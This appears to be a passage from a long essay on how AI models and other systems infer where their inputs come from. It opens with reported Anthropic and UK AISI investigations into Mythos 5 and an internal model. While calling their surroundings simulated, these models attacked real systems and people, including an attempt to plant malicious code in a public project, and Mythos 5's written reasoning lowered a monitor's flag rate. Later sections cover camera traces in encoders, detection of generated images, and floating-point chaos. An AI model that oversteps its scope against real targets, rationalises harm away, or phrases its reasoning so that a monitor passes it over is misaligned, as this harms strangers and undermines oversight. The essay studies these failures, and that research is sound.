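Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from two points, one where the model was still exploring and one where it was about to commit to its harmful plan. The researchers altered the preceding output to make the surroundings look more clearly real or more clearly fake, for instance by changing certificate details, and let the model continue for five turns. At the later point, signs of reality raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real, from about 11% to 88%. It acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns whichever signs it saw.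 At the earlier point, it did so in 74% to 89% of reruns, and the signs again had no significant effect. In one rerun the model wrote that it was dealing with either the real thing or "a very complete simulation", and was "proceeding regardless".

Mythos 5 could evidently draw the inference, because its stated view moved in the right direction when the evidence changed. But the plan hardly depended on that view.

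One edit did stop the plan. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never carried out the harmful step by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. The line was testimony, so the model didn't have to infer where it was. Network software doesn't usually print that a host is not a replica, so a careful reader might have found this line the most suspicious in the transcript.

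A reminder of which systems were in scope also worked if it came immediately before the action. Mythos 5 then stopped at once in 90% of reruns, compared with 40% when three turns of its own activity came between the reminder and the action. Anthropic suspects that the momentum from this activity also affected how the model interpreted new evidence.

The internal research model, by contrast, recognized the name of a real company late in its session, declared the company out of scope and stopped. Anthropic had cited this in July as a reason for cautious optimism. When the researchers reran the session from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, and never when they replaced the name with a fictitious one. They also wrote the opening of the model's reasoning for it. The model always backed off if the opening asserted that the situation was real, never if it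 asserted a simulation, and 14% of the time if the opening was neutral. Once this model had stated that its target was real, it seems to have acted accordingly, but the evidence seldom led it to say so.

How lucky the original outcome was depends on whether successive decisions are independent. If the model had a separate 5.5% chance of stopping every ten actions, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions. If one fixed conviction drove every decision, the model might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

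### Where the reasoning failed

The models had good reason to expect a simulation at the start. Capture-the-flag exercises are often simulated, their builders add realistic detail on purpose, and the operator had said there was no internet access. In July Anthropic described the models' belief as arguably reasonable. But strong evidence should outweigh even a strong prior. Suppose the prompt justified odds of 99 to 1 for a replica, and a replica could pass a certificate check one time in a thousand while a real site almost always would. After the site passes one check, the odds for a replica fall to about 1 to 10, so the probability that the site is real is about 91%.

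Even that calculation overstates the probability of a replica, because it assumes the operator's statement is true. Once a model has loaded many working websites, the statement that it has no internet access can be true only if somebody has built a convincing copy of everything it has visited. Operators misconfigure networks far more often than they build copies of the internet, so operator error should have been the leading hypothesis. In the reasoning that Anthropic quotes, the models seldom mention this possibility.

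Training may have strengthened this expectation. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company thinks this may incline its models to assume they are in one whenever they are uncertain. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that a website or application was only a mock-up, which was true in those episodes. The environments such a model has learned from are largely simulations, which makes them a poor guide to the open internet.

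The replica hypothesis also became compatible with any observation. Mythos 5 remarked that the bot protection on one site "smells like the REAL internet", but one step later it was fairly confident that it was in a simulation. When it found several genuine websites, it concluded that the simulation was very elaborate. When automated security scanners responded to something it had published, it took them for scripted actors.

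A perfect replica would produce the same observations as the real internet, so nothing the model saw could be evidence for it. A flawed replica would produce oddities, but its builder would have had trouble reproducing the certificates. The internal model in effect switched between these two hypotheses, assuming a faithful copy where its surroundings matched the real internet and a careless one where they didn't. Each observation then either raised its confidence that it was in a replica or left that confidence unchanged, but evidence must also be able to lower confidence. If the model had kept to one specific hypothesis, it would have had to explain why a builder who could reproduce the certificates had left out a well-known folder.

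The models also had a reason to conclude that the target was simulated, because only then could they legitimately continue the task. Anthropic tested this by telling the internal model that it could end the exercise without penalty if its environment had failed. In every rerun, the model then gave up within four turns of losing its target. In another experiment, Anthropic showed it only unambiguous signs that its surroundings were real. The model interpreted them correctly and left the real targets alone, but in every case it began to search for other targets that might be simulated.

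Mythos 5's answers under questioning support the same conclusion. It once put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1% and 2%, or less. In 56% of the cases where it admitted some chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it then said it was certain that everything was simulated. In 7%, it stopped or scaled back. It had received no new evidence about the target between the two answers. It also acknowledged possible harm about twice as often, 27% against 13%, when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read.

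Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and the internal model called what it had done "motivated reasoning". The model at least partly conceded bias in every reply, but this deserves little weight because the questioner had just accused it of explaining away one side of the evidence, and language models tend to agree with the people questioning them. Its retreats under questioning are better evidence, because there it moved away from what the questioner was implying.

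Even a 5% chance of harming strangers would have been reason enough to stop. Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act, advises it "to behave as if the consequences may be real" even when it suspects a test (quoted by cheema). A model that followed this advice would leave strangers' systems alone without first having to determine whether the internet it saw was a replica.

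### Stated beliefs

In its July account of the incidents, Anthropic wrote repeatedly that Claude "believed" its surroundings were simulated, and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed, and described the incidents as cases of misalignment instead.

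The change matters in practice because a model's stated belief can also make a monitor less likely to flag its actions. Anthropic ran one of its language-model-based monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript, and it flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers removed the written reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

The interpretability evidence on what Mythos 5 actually believed is limited. Anthropic applied the technique that translates activations into sentences to 234 actions for which the model had written that its environment was simulated. In 44 of them, about 19%, the translation indicated that the environment was real. This technique can invent content. Anthropic regards the result as weak support for a mismatch between what the model wrote and its internal state, and found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of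 misleading anyone.

The other methods also have limits. Small changes in a question's wording changed the answers. The edited transcripts could not reproduce the original environment perfectly, and the reruns started from sessions already full of the model's earlier choices. Anthropic used language models to classify most of the outputs and could not check them all by hand, so it trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The resampling results are troubling whichever view is right, which is part of their value. When the evidence changed, Mythos 5 wrote different things but acted in much the same way.

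### A real person taken for a persona

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released its *Incident Report* on a separate incident there, which the July disclosure did not cover. The report describes 122 runs of a security exercise with several models. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's human maintainer rejected the code. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

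AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so an accidental connection cannot explain the incident. Mythos 5 nevertheless referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". In August, AISI could not say when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world. On October 23, AISI and Anthropic each published an alignment analysis. They had worked independently but shared findings. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that the incident caused no real-world harm.

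For AISI, Järviniemi and colleagues examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, from which Mythos 5 inferred that an AI agent ran the project. Human programmers who use AI assistants keep such files too, so the file is weak evidence that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers listed 15 types of justification that they considered clearly invalid and counted them in the answers of several models. Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model tested, including less capable Claude models, so a simple lack of ability is unlikely to explain them. Every invalid justification they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random errors would sometimes have favoured the opposite conclusion.

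Järviniemi and colleagues also ran a version of the resampling experiment. When a session grows too long for a model to hold, the model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers edited this summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked, that continuing would cause harm and was out of scope. It still continued in every rerun with all 16 additions, and in 3 of 25 reruns when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Five of the six other models tested also frequently continued in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people.

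These reruns took place in simulated settings, where a language model made up the replies of websites and tools on demand. Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated scenarios, in which the models sometimes made the opposite mistake and took a simulation for the real internet. In one, Mythos 5 examined a certificate for the code-hosting site GitHub, reasoned that no practice network could possess the genuine key, and concluded that it had reached the real GitHub. The argument would have been sound if the certificate check had really taken place, but the simulator had written the result, so the certificate was only as trustworthy as the channel that reported it. In another run, Claude Opus 5 noted that the "ok" from its checking tool might be made up.

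In 89% of its runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. The other models mostly did not identify the fabrication, and more often stated that the services they reached were real than simulated. Mythos 5 therefore had no fixed tendency to call everything a simulation. This fits the idea that its conclusion depended partly on what the task required, but the two settings differed in too many other ways to establish that.

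### Why the newer models behaved better

In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. In September, Anthropic had found a smaller improvement in its own simulations, where it measured a broader class of severely harmful actions. These occurred in 82% of runs for Mythos 5, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

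These numbers are hard to interpret because a model may be more willing to attack its targets if it thinks they are simulated, but may behave well if it thinks its alignment is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the later Claude models raised it much more often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being evaluated.

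In September, Anthropic identified training as the cause. It had left certain exercises out of Mythos 5's final training, including some that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and it now considers the omission a mistake. To check this explanation, the company continued training a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 with a larger set of such exercises. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to alignment because awareness rose so much at the same time.

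Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that training made some difference, since both versions came from the same starting point. But the comparison used simulated scenarios, so the extra exercises could also have taught the model to recognize an alignment test. Reruns of the real incidents avoid part of this problem because everything before the tested model takes over is authentic. Starting from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5.1 declined to proceed about 85% of the time, compared with 23% for Mythos 5. The improvement was not uniform, since Opus 5 almost never declined when it took over from the internal research model at the point where that model began to engage its neighbours.

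Both organizations have asked METR for an independent review. Anthropic's agreement gives METR access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. AISI is sharing its own transcripts. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026.

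## Traces of cameras and generators in images and text

Unlike the Claude models, which wrote down why they took the internet for a replica, most networks that respond to the origin of their inputs give no reasons, and often nobody meant them to respond to it. *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (2015) describes an early example. Doersch, Gupta and Efros wanted a network to learn about objects from unlabelled photographs. They cut two square patches from a photograph and trained the network to work out which of eight positions around the first patch the second came from. Anyone who recognizes a cat's ear and a cat's face can do this, so they expected the task to force the network to learn what objects look like.

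To prevent shortcuts, they also left a gap of about half a patch between patches and shifted each patch at random by up to seven pixels, so that the network couldn't match them by continuing lines and textures across the border. The network found another shortcut anyway. Lenses focus different wavelengths of light slightly differently, which is called chromatic aberration, and in some cameras this shrinks the green part of the picture towards the centre relative to the red and blue. Edges then have faint green and magenta fringes that vary with their position in the picture. The network could use these fringes to estimate where each patch had been relative to the lens, and then compare the estimates for two patches to solve the task without recognising what the picture showed.

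To confirm this, Doersch and colleagues trained another network to predict a patch's position in the photograph. On the 10% of images where it did best, its error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. The best 10% of any set of guesses will look good, but the error rose to 0.321 when they removed the colour difference between green and magenta, which is more convincing evidence. The cue is also unreliable because aberration varies between lenses, as *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) points out.

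The first network used a trace of the lens, but it could not have concluded anything about lenses because its only possible outputs were eight positions.

### What 47 encoders carry

A visual encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other programs use to sort, search or describe images. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) covers 47 encoders of three kinds. Supervised encoders learn from images whose contents people have labelled, self-supervised ones learn from images alone, and vision-language encoders such as OpenAI's CLIP learn to match images with captions.

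The researchers compressed, sharpened or resized images by known amounts, often too subtly for a person to notice, and ran them through each encoder without changing the encoder. They then trained a linear classifier to recover the setting from the embedding. A linear classifier just computes weighted sums of the numbers in the embedding, so it succeeds only if the embedding already represents the information in a simple form. There were six compression settings and three each for sharpening and resizing, so guessing would be right 17% of the time for compression and 33% for the other two. With the best vision-language encoders, the classifier was more than 80% accurate on all three. The formula used to fill in pixels during resizing was harder to recover, but accuracy with the best encoders was still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

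Camera effects were harder to isolate, because people photograph different things with different cameras and a classifier might guess the camera from the subject. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr, with the camera details stored in each file. They blacked out the central 95% of every image, which was enough to stop the encoders from recognizing objects, and made sure that no photographer appeared in both the training and the test images. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. Classifiers were more than 20% accurate with every vision-language encoder, and more than 30% accurate with a few. They were still wrong about most photographs, but the remaining border contained some information about who made the camera. Accuracy was higher without the masking, so the subject also helps identify the camera to some extent.

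In these experiments, the embeddings contained information about the camera, but outside researchers drew all the conclusions from it. They chose the question, supplied the right answers for thousands of images and trained the classifier that read the embeddings. The encoder itself has no output for identifying a camera. The same caution applies to the direction that Heidari and colleagues found in the activations of language models.

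Information can also influence what a system does without the system drawing a conclusion from it. Ramos and colleagues had a program name the object in an image by a vote among the labelled images with the closest embeddings. When compression settings were unrelated to the objects, accuracy was only slightly lower than when all images had the same setting. But some encoders did much worse when images of the correct object had a different setting from the test image and images of other objects had the same setting as it. JPEG compression had the largest effect.

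The type of camera mattered too. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and used one picture from each pair to search for the other. One encoder found the match almost every time when the other candidates came from a different type of camera than the search picture. When they came from the same type as the search picture, it succeeded less than 85% of the time. The encoder had placed some pictures of different things closer together than two pictures of the same thing, apparently because similar cameras had taken them.

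Training seems to determine how much of this information an encoder retains. Self-supervised encoders, which retained the least, learn from images with deliberately distorted colours and framing, so their training favours ignoring such differences. When Ramos and colleagues trained a vision-language encoder with similar distortions, the traces of processing became much weaker. Distortions can't be the whole explanation, since the SigLIP encoders were trained without heavy ones and still retain less information about compression than other vision-language encoders.

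### Naming the dataset and the writer

In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros introduced a game called Name That Dataset, in which a classifier sees an image and has to pick the research collection it came from. The game would be nearly impossible if the collections were fair samples of the visual world, but their classifier did far better than chance with 12 collections. Liu and He (2024) repeated the test in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* with three large collections of web images, YFCC, CC and DataComp. Their network was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He randomly split a single collection into three datasets. The network could memorize the training images but did no better than chance on new ones, so in the original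 test it must have learned differences between the collections.

Researchers disagree about what those differences are. When Liu and He blurred the images, added noise and reduced the resolution, accuracy stayed high, so they inferred that the network was using more than low-level traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) offer another explanation in *What Are We Really Measuring?*. The collections store images at different typical sizes, and shrinking an image to the size a network accepts leaves marks that depend on its original size. To test this, they gave three trained classifiers meaningless computer-generated textures. The classifiers assigned between 746 and 831 of 1,000 textures to DataComp when the textures measured 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in that collection. At 640 by 640 pixels, a size more typical of CC, they assigned about half to CC.

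An extra resizing step, which disturbs these marks, lowered accuracy on real images from about 85% to about 70%. That is still twice the chance rate, and it's unclear how much of the remaining accuracy comes from content and how much from surviving marks. Saleknia and Sabokrou argue that content contributes little, because when a program grouped the images by content without labels, the groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the textures, because grouping without labels follows the largest differences between images, such as beaches versus dogs, and can miss smaller but consistent ones. A linear classifier that had labels and used the same type of encoder was right 67% of the time, although resizing marks may have helped it too. The network did identify the sources, and the dispute is only about which cues it used.

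Text identifies its source even more clearly. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected answers to the same prompts from 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, and trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each. It identified which model had written a new answer 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. To find out where the differences lay, they removed one kind of information at a time. Accuracy was still 88.9% with the punctuation gone and the words in random order, but 39.1% with the letters scrambled, so word choice matters far more than spelling patterns or word order. When another model paraphrased the answers or translated them into Chinese, accuracy stayed above 91%, and it was 58.1% even for one-paragraph summaries. The models evidently differ in what they choose to mention as well as in how they phrase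 it. These differences complicated the tests of evaluation awareness, where judges reacted to the writer as well as to the test.

However, a writing style doesn't always identify the model that produced the text, because a model can pick up its style from the text it was trained on. When Sun and colleagues trained two different models on the same conversations written by ChatGPT, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing gives 50%. They also trained two copies of a single model, each on answers from a different model, and a classifier could then tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

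Another experiment left one model out of the classifier's training to see which of the remaining models the classifier would name instead. When Grok was left out, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. It had no way to answer "none of these", so it named the closest match on its list. Similarly, a learner that hasn't thought of the true origin of its inputs can only choose among the origins it has thought of.

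### How enlarging an image leaves a pattern

Researchers sometimes understand how a trace arises, which makes it much better evidence. Around 2020 the leading image generators were generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which one network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. A GAN starts from a short list of random numbers, 100 in one well-known case, and enlarges it in stages into a picture of about a million pixels. Each enlargement, called upsampling, typically doubles the width and height, so the program has to fill in the new pixels.

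The effect shows up in the image's frequency spectrum. Any image is a sum of waves. Slow waves, with low frequencies, make up smooth areas such as sky, while rapid ones make up edges and fine texture. In photographs, the strength of the waves falls off steadily towards high frequencies. For a single row of *N* pixels with values *a*₀ to *a*ₙ₋₁ (where *n* = *N*), the strength of frequency *k* comes from the Fourier transform:

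*A*(*k*) = Σ *aⱼ* · e^(−2πi·*jk*/*N*), summed over *j* = 0, …, *N* − 1

Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, work out what happens when the row doubles in length. One common method puts a zero after every pixel. The old pixel *j* now sits at position 2*j* in a row of length 2*N*, and the zeros add nothing to the sum, so:

*A*ᵘᵖ(*k*) = Σ *aⱼ* · e^(−2πi·2*jk*/2*N*) = Σ *aⱼ* · e^(−2πi·*jk*/*N*), for *k* = 0, …, 2*N* − 1

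The 2s cancel, which leaves the old formula. That formula repeats every *N* steps, and *k* now runs through 2*N* of them, so the old spectrum appears twice. The extra copy adds rapid waves that the original row did not contain. For example, a plain grey row with the values 5, 5, 5, 5 becomes 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, which alternates as fast as a row of pixels can.

The generator then smooths the result with learned filters, but Durall and colleagues show that a typical filter, three pixels wide, is too small to remove the copy. Another common method fills each gap with the average of its neighbours. That turns the grey row into an even row of fives, but in a detailed picture it makes the rapid waves too weak instead of too strong.

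The copies can form a grid when an image's width and height are doubled several times. Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, averaged the spectra of 10,000 images from each of four GANs trained to generate images of dogs, and often found grid-like patterns. To test the cause, they trained three versions of one GAN on photographs of bedrooms, changing only the upsampling method. Smoother methods left fainter patterns. A linear classifier using the spectra distinguished generated bedrooms from real ones with 98.2% accuracy for the crudest method, which copies the nearest pixel, and 86.0% and 84.2% accuracy for two smoother ones. Upsampling must therefore be at least part of the cause.

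The same kind of classifier was right every time on large pictures of faces. Frank and colleagues also trained a small network to tell whether a picture of a bedroom was a photograph and, if not, which of four GANs had made it. It was right 99.6% of the time. When they blurred about half of the test pictures, its accuracy fell to 61.4%, so it must have been wrong about most of the blurred ones. Training it on blurred pictures as well raised its accuracy to 93.6%, so enough of the trace had survived the blur for the network to learn to use it.

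Most current image generators work on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then turns into pixels. The decoder is half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image and restore it. A picture that has come out of an autoencoder changes less when it goes through the same one again than a photograph does, and the change is very small. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) measured this change for several versions of the generator Stable Diffusion, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of photographs. With the generator's exact decoder, the method caught 94% to 100% of the generated images. With a nearly identical version of the decoder, it caught 7% to 42%. For one of the four generators, Pandey identified the matching version only after seeing the results, but the other three show the same contrast.

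### Detectors on new generators and everyday images

High scores for detectors of generated images require some caution, because they can partly reflect how the benchmark's images were processed. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) showed that detectors trained on GenImage, a widely used collection in which only the real images are JPEG files, had partly learned to recognize JPEG compression and image size. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reported that one method even appeared to detect generated images in GenImage better after heavy compression, but that this apparent improvement halved when all the images started in the same format.

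Differences in file format, size and processing still distort tests of AI-image detectors. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes a detector that scored 0.9999 out of 1, but only 0.7254 after the researchers converted the generated images to the format of the real ones. In Chameleon, a benchmark of images from the web, Pandey found that every real image is exactly 500 pixels wide, but only one of the 11,170 generated images is, so a program could classify almost all of them correctly by width alone. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) varied the processing of real and generated images independently, in 16 combinations. The scores of most trained detectors changed widely, in directions that differed between detectors.

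Even without such shortcuts, many detectors do much worse on generators they weren't trained on. In *SciFigDetect* (2026), a benchmark of scientific figures, detectors trained on figures from one of two generators did far better on that generator's figures than on the other's. Compression and resizing, which social networks routinely apply, weaken or remove fine traces, as *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) notes. In Pandey's experiments, either a mild blur or one resize followed by a JPEG save lowered the detection rate for generated images by 19 to 27 percentage points for the trained autoencoder-based detectors, and by at most 8 points for a detector that relied more on the picture's content.

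The best recent detectors are more robust to image degradation. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) tested five of them on images from 20 sources. As compression went from very light to very heavy, GAPL's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 74.7%, while that of CuRe, the paper's own method, fell only from 92.8% to 90.4%. *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) removed the format bias from GenImage and still found average accuracies of about 91% to 92% for three detectors across 14 kinds of degradation. Results on newer generators are uneven. In *DailyBench* (2026), the detector FPD was almost always right about images from Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image 2 under mild compression, but under heavy compression it classified only 73.8% of the images in the Stable Diffusion 3.5 test correctly.

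In all these tests, the researchers did the compression themselves. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, often as evidence for news stories, and 638 photographs of similar subjects. Ten specialized visual detectors averaged 58% balanced accuracy, which gives both kinds of image equal weight, so guessing would score 50%. Each detector scored below its own average on eight older benchmarks, with one dropping from 95% to 61%.

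The collection is difficult partly because it includes small edits. In one photograph, somebody had removed two parked vehicles to make it look as if a fire hazard had been cleared. Most of that picture came from a camera, so a detector that looks for traces of generation across the whole image has little to find.

On images shown without any surrounding post or collage, general-purpose AI models, which can discuss pictures as well as classify them, averaged 73%, and the best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reached 79%. These models can also use their knowledge of events. For example, Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign in flames partly because the sign had survived the wildfire in question. A surrounding post or collage can give the models further clues. Of the 126 AI images that had one, Gemini recognized 78% with it included and 60% without it. However, a caption or watermark that mentions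 AI is testimony about the image's origin rather than a trace left by the generator.

### What a trace marks

A trace is evidence of the process that left it, but that process may have been used for something other than generating an image. Photo software, for example, also upsamples when it enlarges a photograph. Pandey passed real photographs through an autoencoder, which changed them too little to notice, and a detector trained on such copies flagged 98% of them. The flags correctly identified pictures that had been through an autoencoder, but it would be wrong to conclude that the scenes were invented. Sun and colleagues' experiments provide a similar example for text, since an answer in ChatGPT's style may have been written by another model that learned from ChatGPT.

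Filming a real video off a screen can make it look more synthetic to a detector. The organizers of a detection contest described in *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (2026) played videos on a screen and filmed the screen with another camera. They expected this to make synthetic videos look more real. Instead, the detectors treated the unfamiliar channel as a sign of generation, so the re-filmed real videos scored closer to the synthetic ones and the rate of false alarms rose.

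Inferring from the process that an image was generated therefore requires a second likelihood ratio, which is how much more often generated images undergo the process than real ones do. This ratio can change while the trace stays the same. If photographers began storing their pictures with autoencoders, the trace would be just as reliable a sign of the decoder, but a much weaker sign that the picture was generated.

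The absence of a trace is evidence only against processes that would have left it. Suppose a test catches 94% of the images from a particular decoder and wrongly flags 5% of photographs, as in the weakest of Pandey's results for exact decoders. A negative result is then about 16 times as likely for a photograph as for an image from that decoder, so it is strong evidence against that decoder. If the test catches only 7% of the images from a nearly identical decoder, a negative result is almost as likely for those images as for photographs (93% against 95%) and barely changes the odds. It changes them even less for a generator that uses no such decoder and triggers the test no more often than photographs do.

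On the circulating images that Yu and colleagues collected, the visual detectors flagged an average of 27.6% of the AI images and 11.6% of the photographs as AI-made. If an image is initially as likely to be AI-made as not, a verdict of "AI" from a detector with these rates raises the probability that it is AI-made to about 70%, while a verdict of "real" lowers it only to about 45%.

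## Rounding errors, random numbers and the identity of a processor

An image detector has to learn most of the traces it looks for from examples. The traces of computer arithmetic are easier to reason about, because we can work out on paper what a machine with a limited number of digits will do. They are also among the first traces to look for in a world that ran on a computer.

Computers usually store fractions in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits and an exponent that sets the position of the binary point. The common 32-bit version, single precision, keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can represent just over a billion numbers between 0 and 1, and they lie closer together near 0. If the result of a calculation falls between two of these numbers, the machine normally rounds it to the nearer one. One third, for example, needs rounding because its binary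 expansion, 0.010101…, never ends.

### The doubling map

A very simple rule shows how much a limit on digits can matter. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, and drop the whole-number part:

*x* → 2*x* mod 1

In exact arithmetic, almost every starting point produces a path that never repeats and spends equal time in intervals of equal length. Exceptions include fractions such as 1/3, which alternates with 2/3. The rule is also chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference between two starting points grows until their paths are unrelated. Here the difference doubles at every step.

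In binary notation, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole-number part deletes the digit that crosses the point. Starting from 11/16, which is 0.1011 in binary, the path is:

0.1011 → 0.011 → 0.11 → 0.1 → 0

Unlike an endless string of digits, a stored number eventually runs out of digits and then stays at 0. A typical single-precision number lasts about two dozen steps. Boghosian, Coveney and Wang (2019) point out in *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems* that more digits only delay the end. Very small starting values last longer because they begin with a row of zeros, but Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026) found in *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision* that every single-precision starting value reaches 0 within 149 steps.

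Each step in this collapse is exact, because doubling a binary number requires no rounding. The machine rounded only when it stored the starting value. The computed path is therefore a true path of the doubling map, though an extremely untypical one, and checking each step against the rule would reveal no error.

### What an inhabitant could conclude

Suppose a learner lives in a world that follows this rule and can see only whether *x* is in the lower or the upper half. (Its memory has to be stored somewhere else, or the memory would end at zero too.) It sees the binary digits of the starting point, one per step, with 0 for the lower half and 1 for the upper. From 11/16 it sees upper, lower, upper, upper, then lower forever.

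If numbers in that world have unlimited digits and the starting point was random, each digit is like an independent coin toss, and the probability of thirty lower halves in a row is about one in a billion. If no number in that world has more than four digits, the same run is certain after the fourth step. Each further lower half doubles the likelihood ratio in favour of short numbers, so the learner could soon be nearly sure that it is not watching a randomly chosen number with unlimited digits.

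This is about as good as evidence for a digital world can get, but it depends on what the learner already knows. The learner has to know the doubling rule independently of the collapse, since a different rule could also bring *x* to zero. It has to trust that its instrument hasn't stuck. It also has to assume that the starting point was random, because a continuous world that its creator deliberately started at 11/16 would have collapsed at the same step.

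The collapse also depends on how the rule's multiplier relates to the number base. On a machine that stores a fixed number of base-3 digits after the point, the doubling rule takes 1/9 to 2/9, 4/9, 8/9, 7/9, 5/9 and back to 1/9, so it never reaches zero. Boghosian and colleagues note that a base-3 machine would have the same problem with multipliers that are multiples of three. An inhabitant who saw doubling collapse from every starting point could therefore infer that its world stores numbers in base 2 or a power of 2, such as 4 or 8.

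None of this shows that a computer runs the world. Numbers there might just have finitely many digits, and losing one at each step might be a law of nature. That would give every observation exactly the same probability as a computer with short numbers would, so no observation can change the odds between the two explanations. An outsider who knows human computers might recognize single precision if typical numbers ran out after about 24 binary digits. The inhabitant knows of no machines outside its world, so it would have to treat 24 as a constant of nature.

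### Averages that come out wrong

Researchers who simulate weather, turbulence or molecules have known for decades that they cannot follow a single chaotic path for long. They rely on averages over many paths or long times, hoping that the errors in individual paths do not add up to a systematic one. Boghosian and colleagues tested this hope on a family of rules that multiply by some number β instead of 2:

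*x* → β*x* mod 1

Mathematicians know the exact long-run averages for these rules, so the researchers could compare the computer's results with them. To make the comparison as favorable to the computer as possible, they worked out what infinitely many single-precision runs of infinite length would produce. They could do this because a machine with finitely many numbers must eventually return to one it has already visited, after which it repeats the same cycle. They found every such cycle, traced which of the billion starting values led to it, and averaged over the cycles with the appropriate weights.

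For even values of β, every computed sequence ended at zero. For odd values, the averages were nearly right, although the errors were still about a hundred times larger than rounding alone would explain. Fractional values were the most worrying because the results looked plausible but were wrong. Averages of powers of *x* were off by up to about 2.5% for β = 5/4, 7.5% for β = 3/2 and 14% for β = 4/3. At β = 3/2, the exact rule has cycles of every length from three steps upwards, but the computer produced only ten cycles, the longest of which took 11,050 steps.

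Defenders of such simulations often cite the shadowing lemma, a theorem that for certain chaotic systems some true path stays close to the computed one. Boghosian and colleagues reply that this true path may be very atypical. The doubling map is a good example, since its computed path is a true path but still gives a useless average.

They also argue that higher precision would not solve the problem. A binary number of any finite length is a fraction with a power of two in the denominator, so the machine can never reach the cycle between 1/3 and 2/3, however many digits it has. This was an extrapolation from single precision. Ah-Weng and Coveney have since compared every precision from 1 to 24 binary digits on four chaotic rules. More digits often reduced the error, but not always. For the logistic map, *x* → 4*x*(1 − *x*), a standard example of chaos, the long-run error was about six times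 larger with 24 digits than with 23.

Their explanation is that rounding can send two numbers to the same successor but never sends one number to two. Paths therefore merge and do not separate again, and a number that no other number leads to cannot appear after the first step. For the logistic map in single precision, fewer than a million of the billion numbers are still reachable after 100 steps. This effect takes time to appear, so a longer simulation can give a worse answer. When the simulation started from an even spread of values, the average was most accurate after 95 steps, with an error about 200 times smaller than in an infinitely long run. An inhabitant of such a world who collected statistics early in its history would notice nothing wrong.

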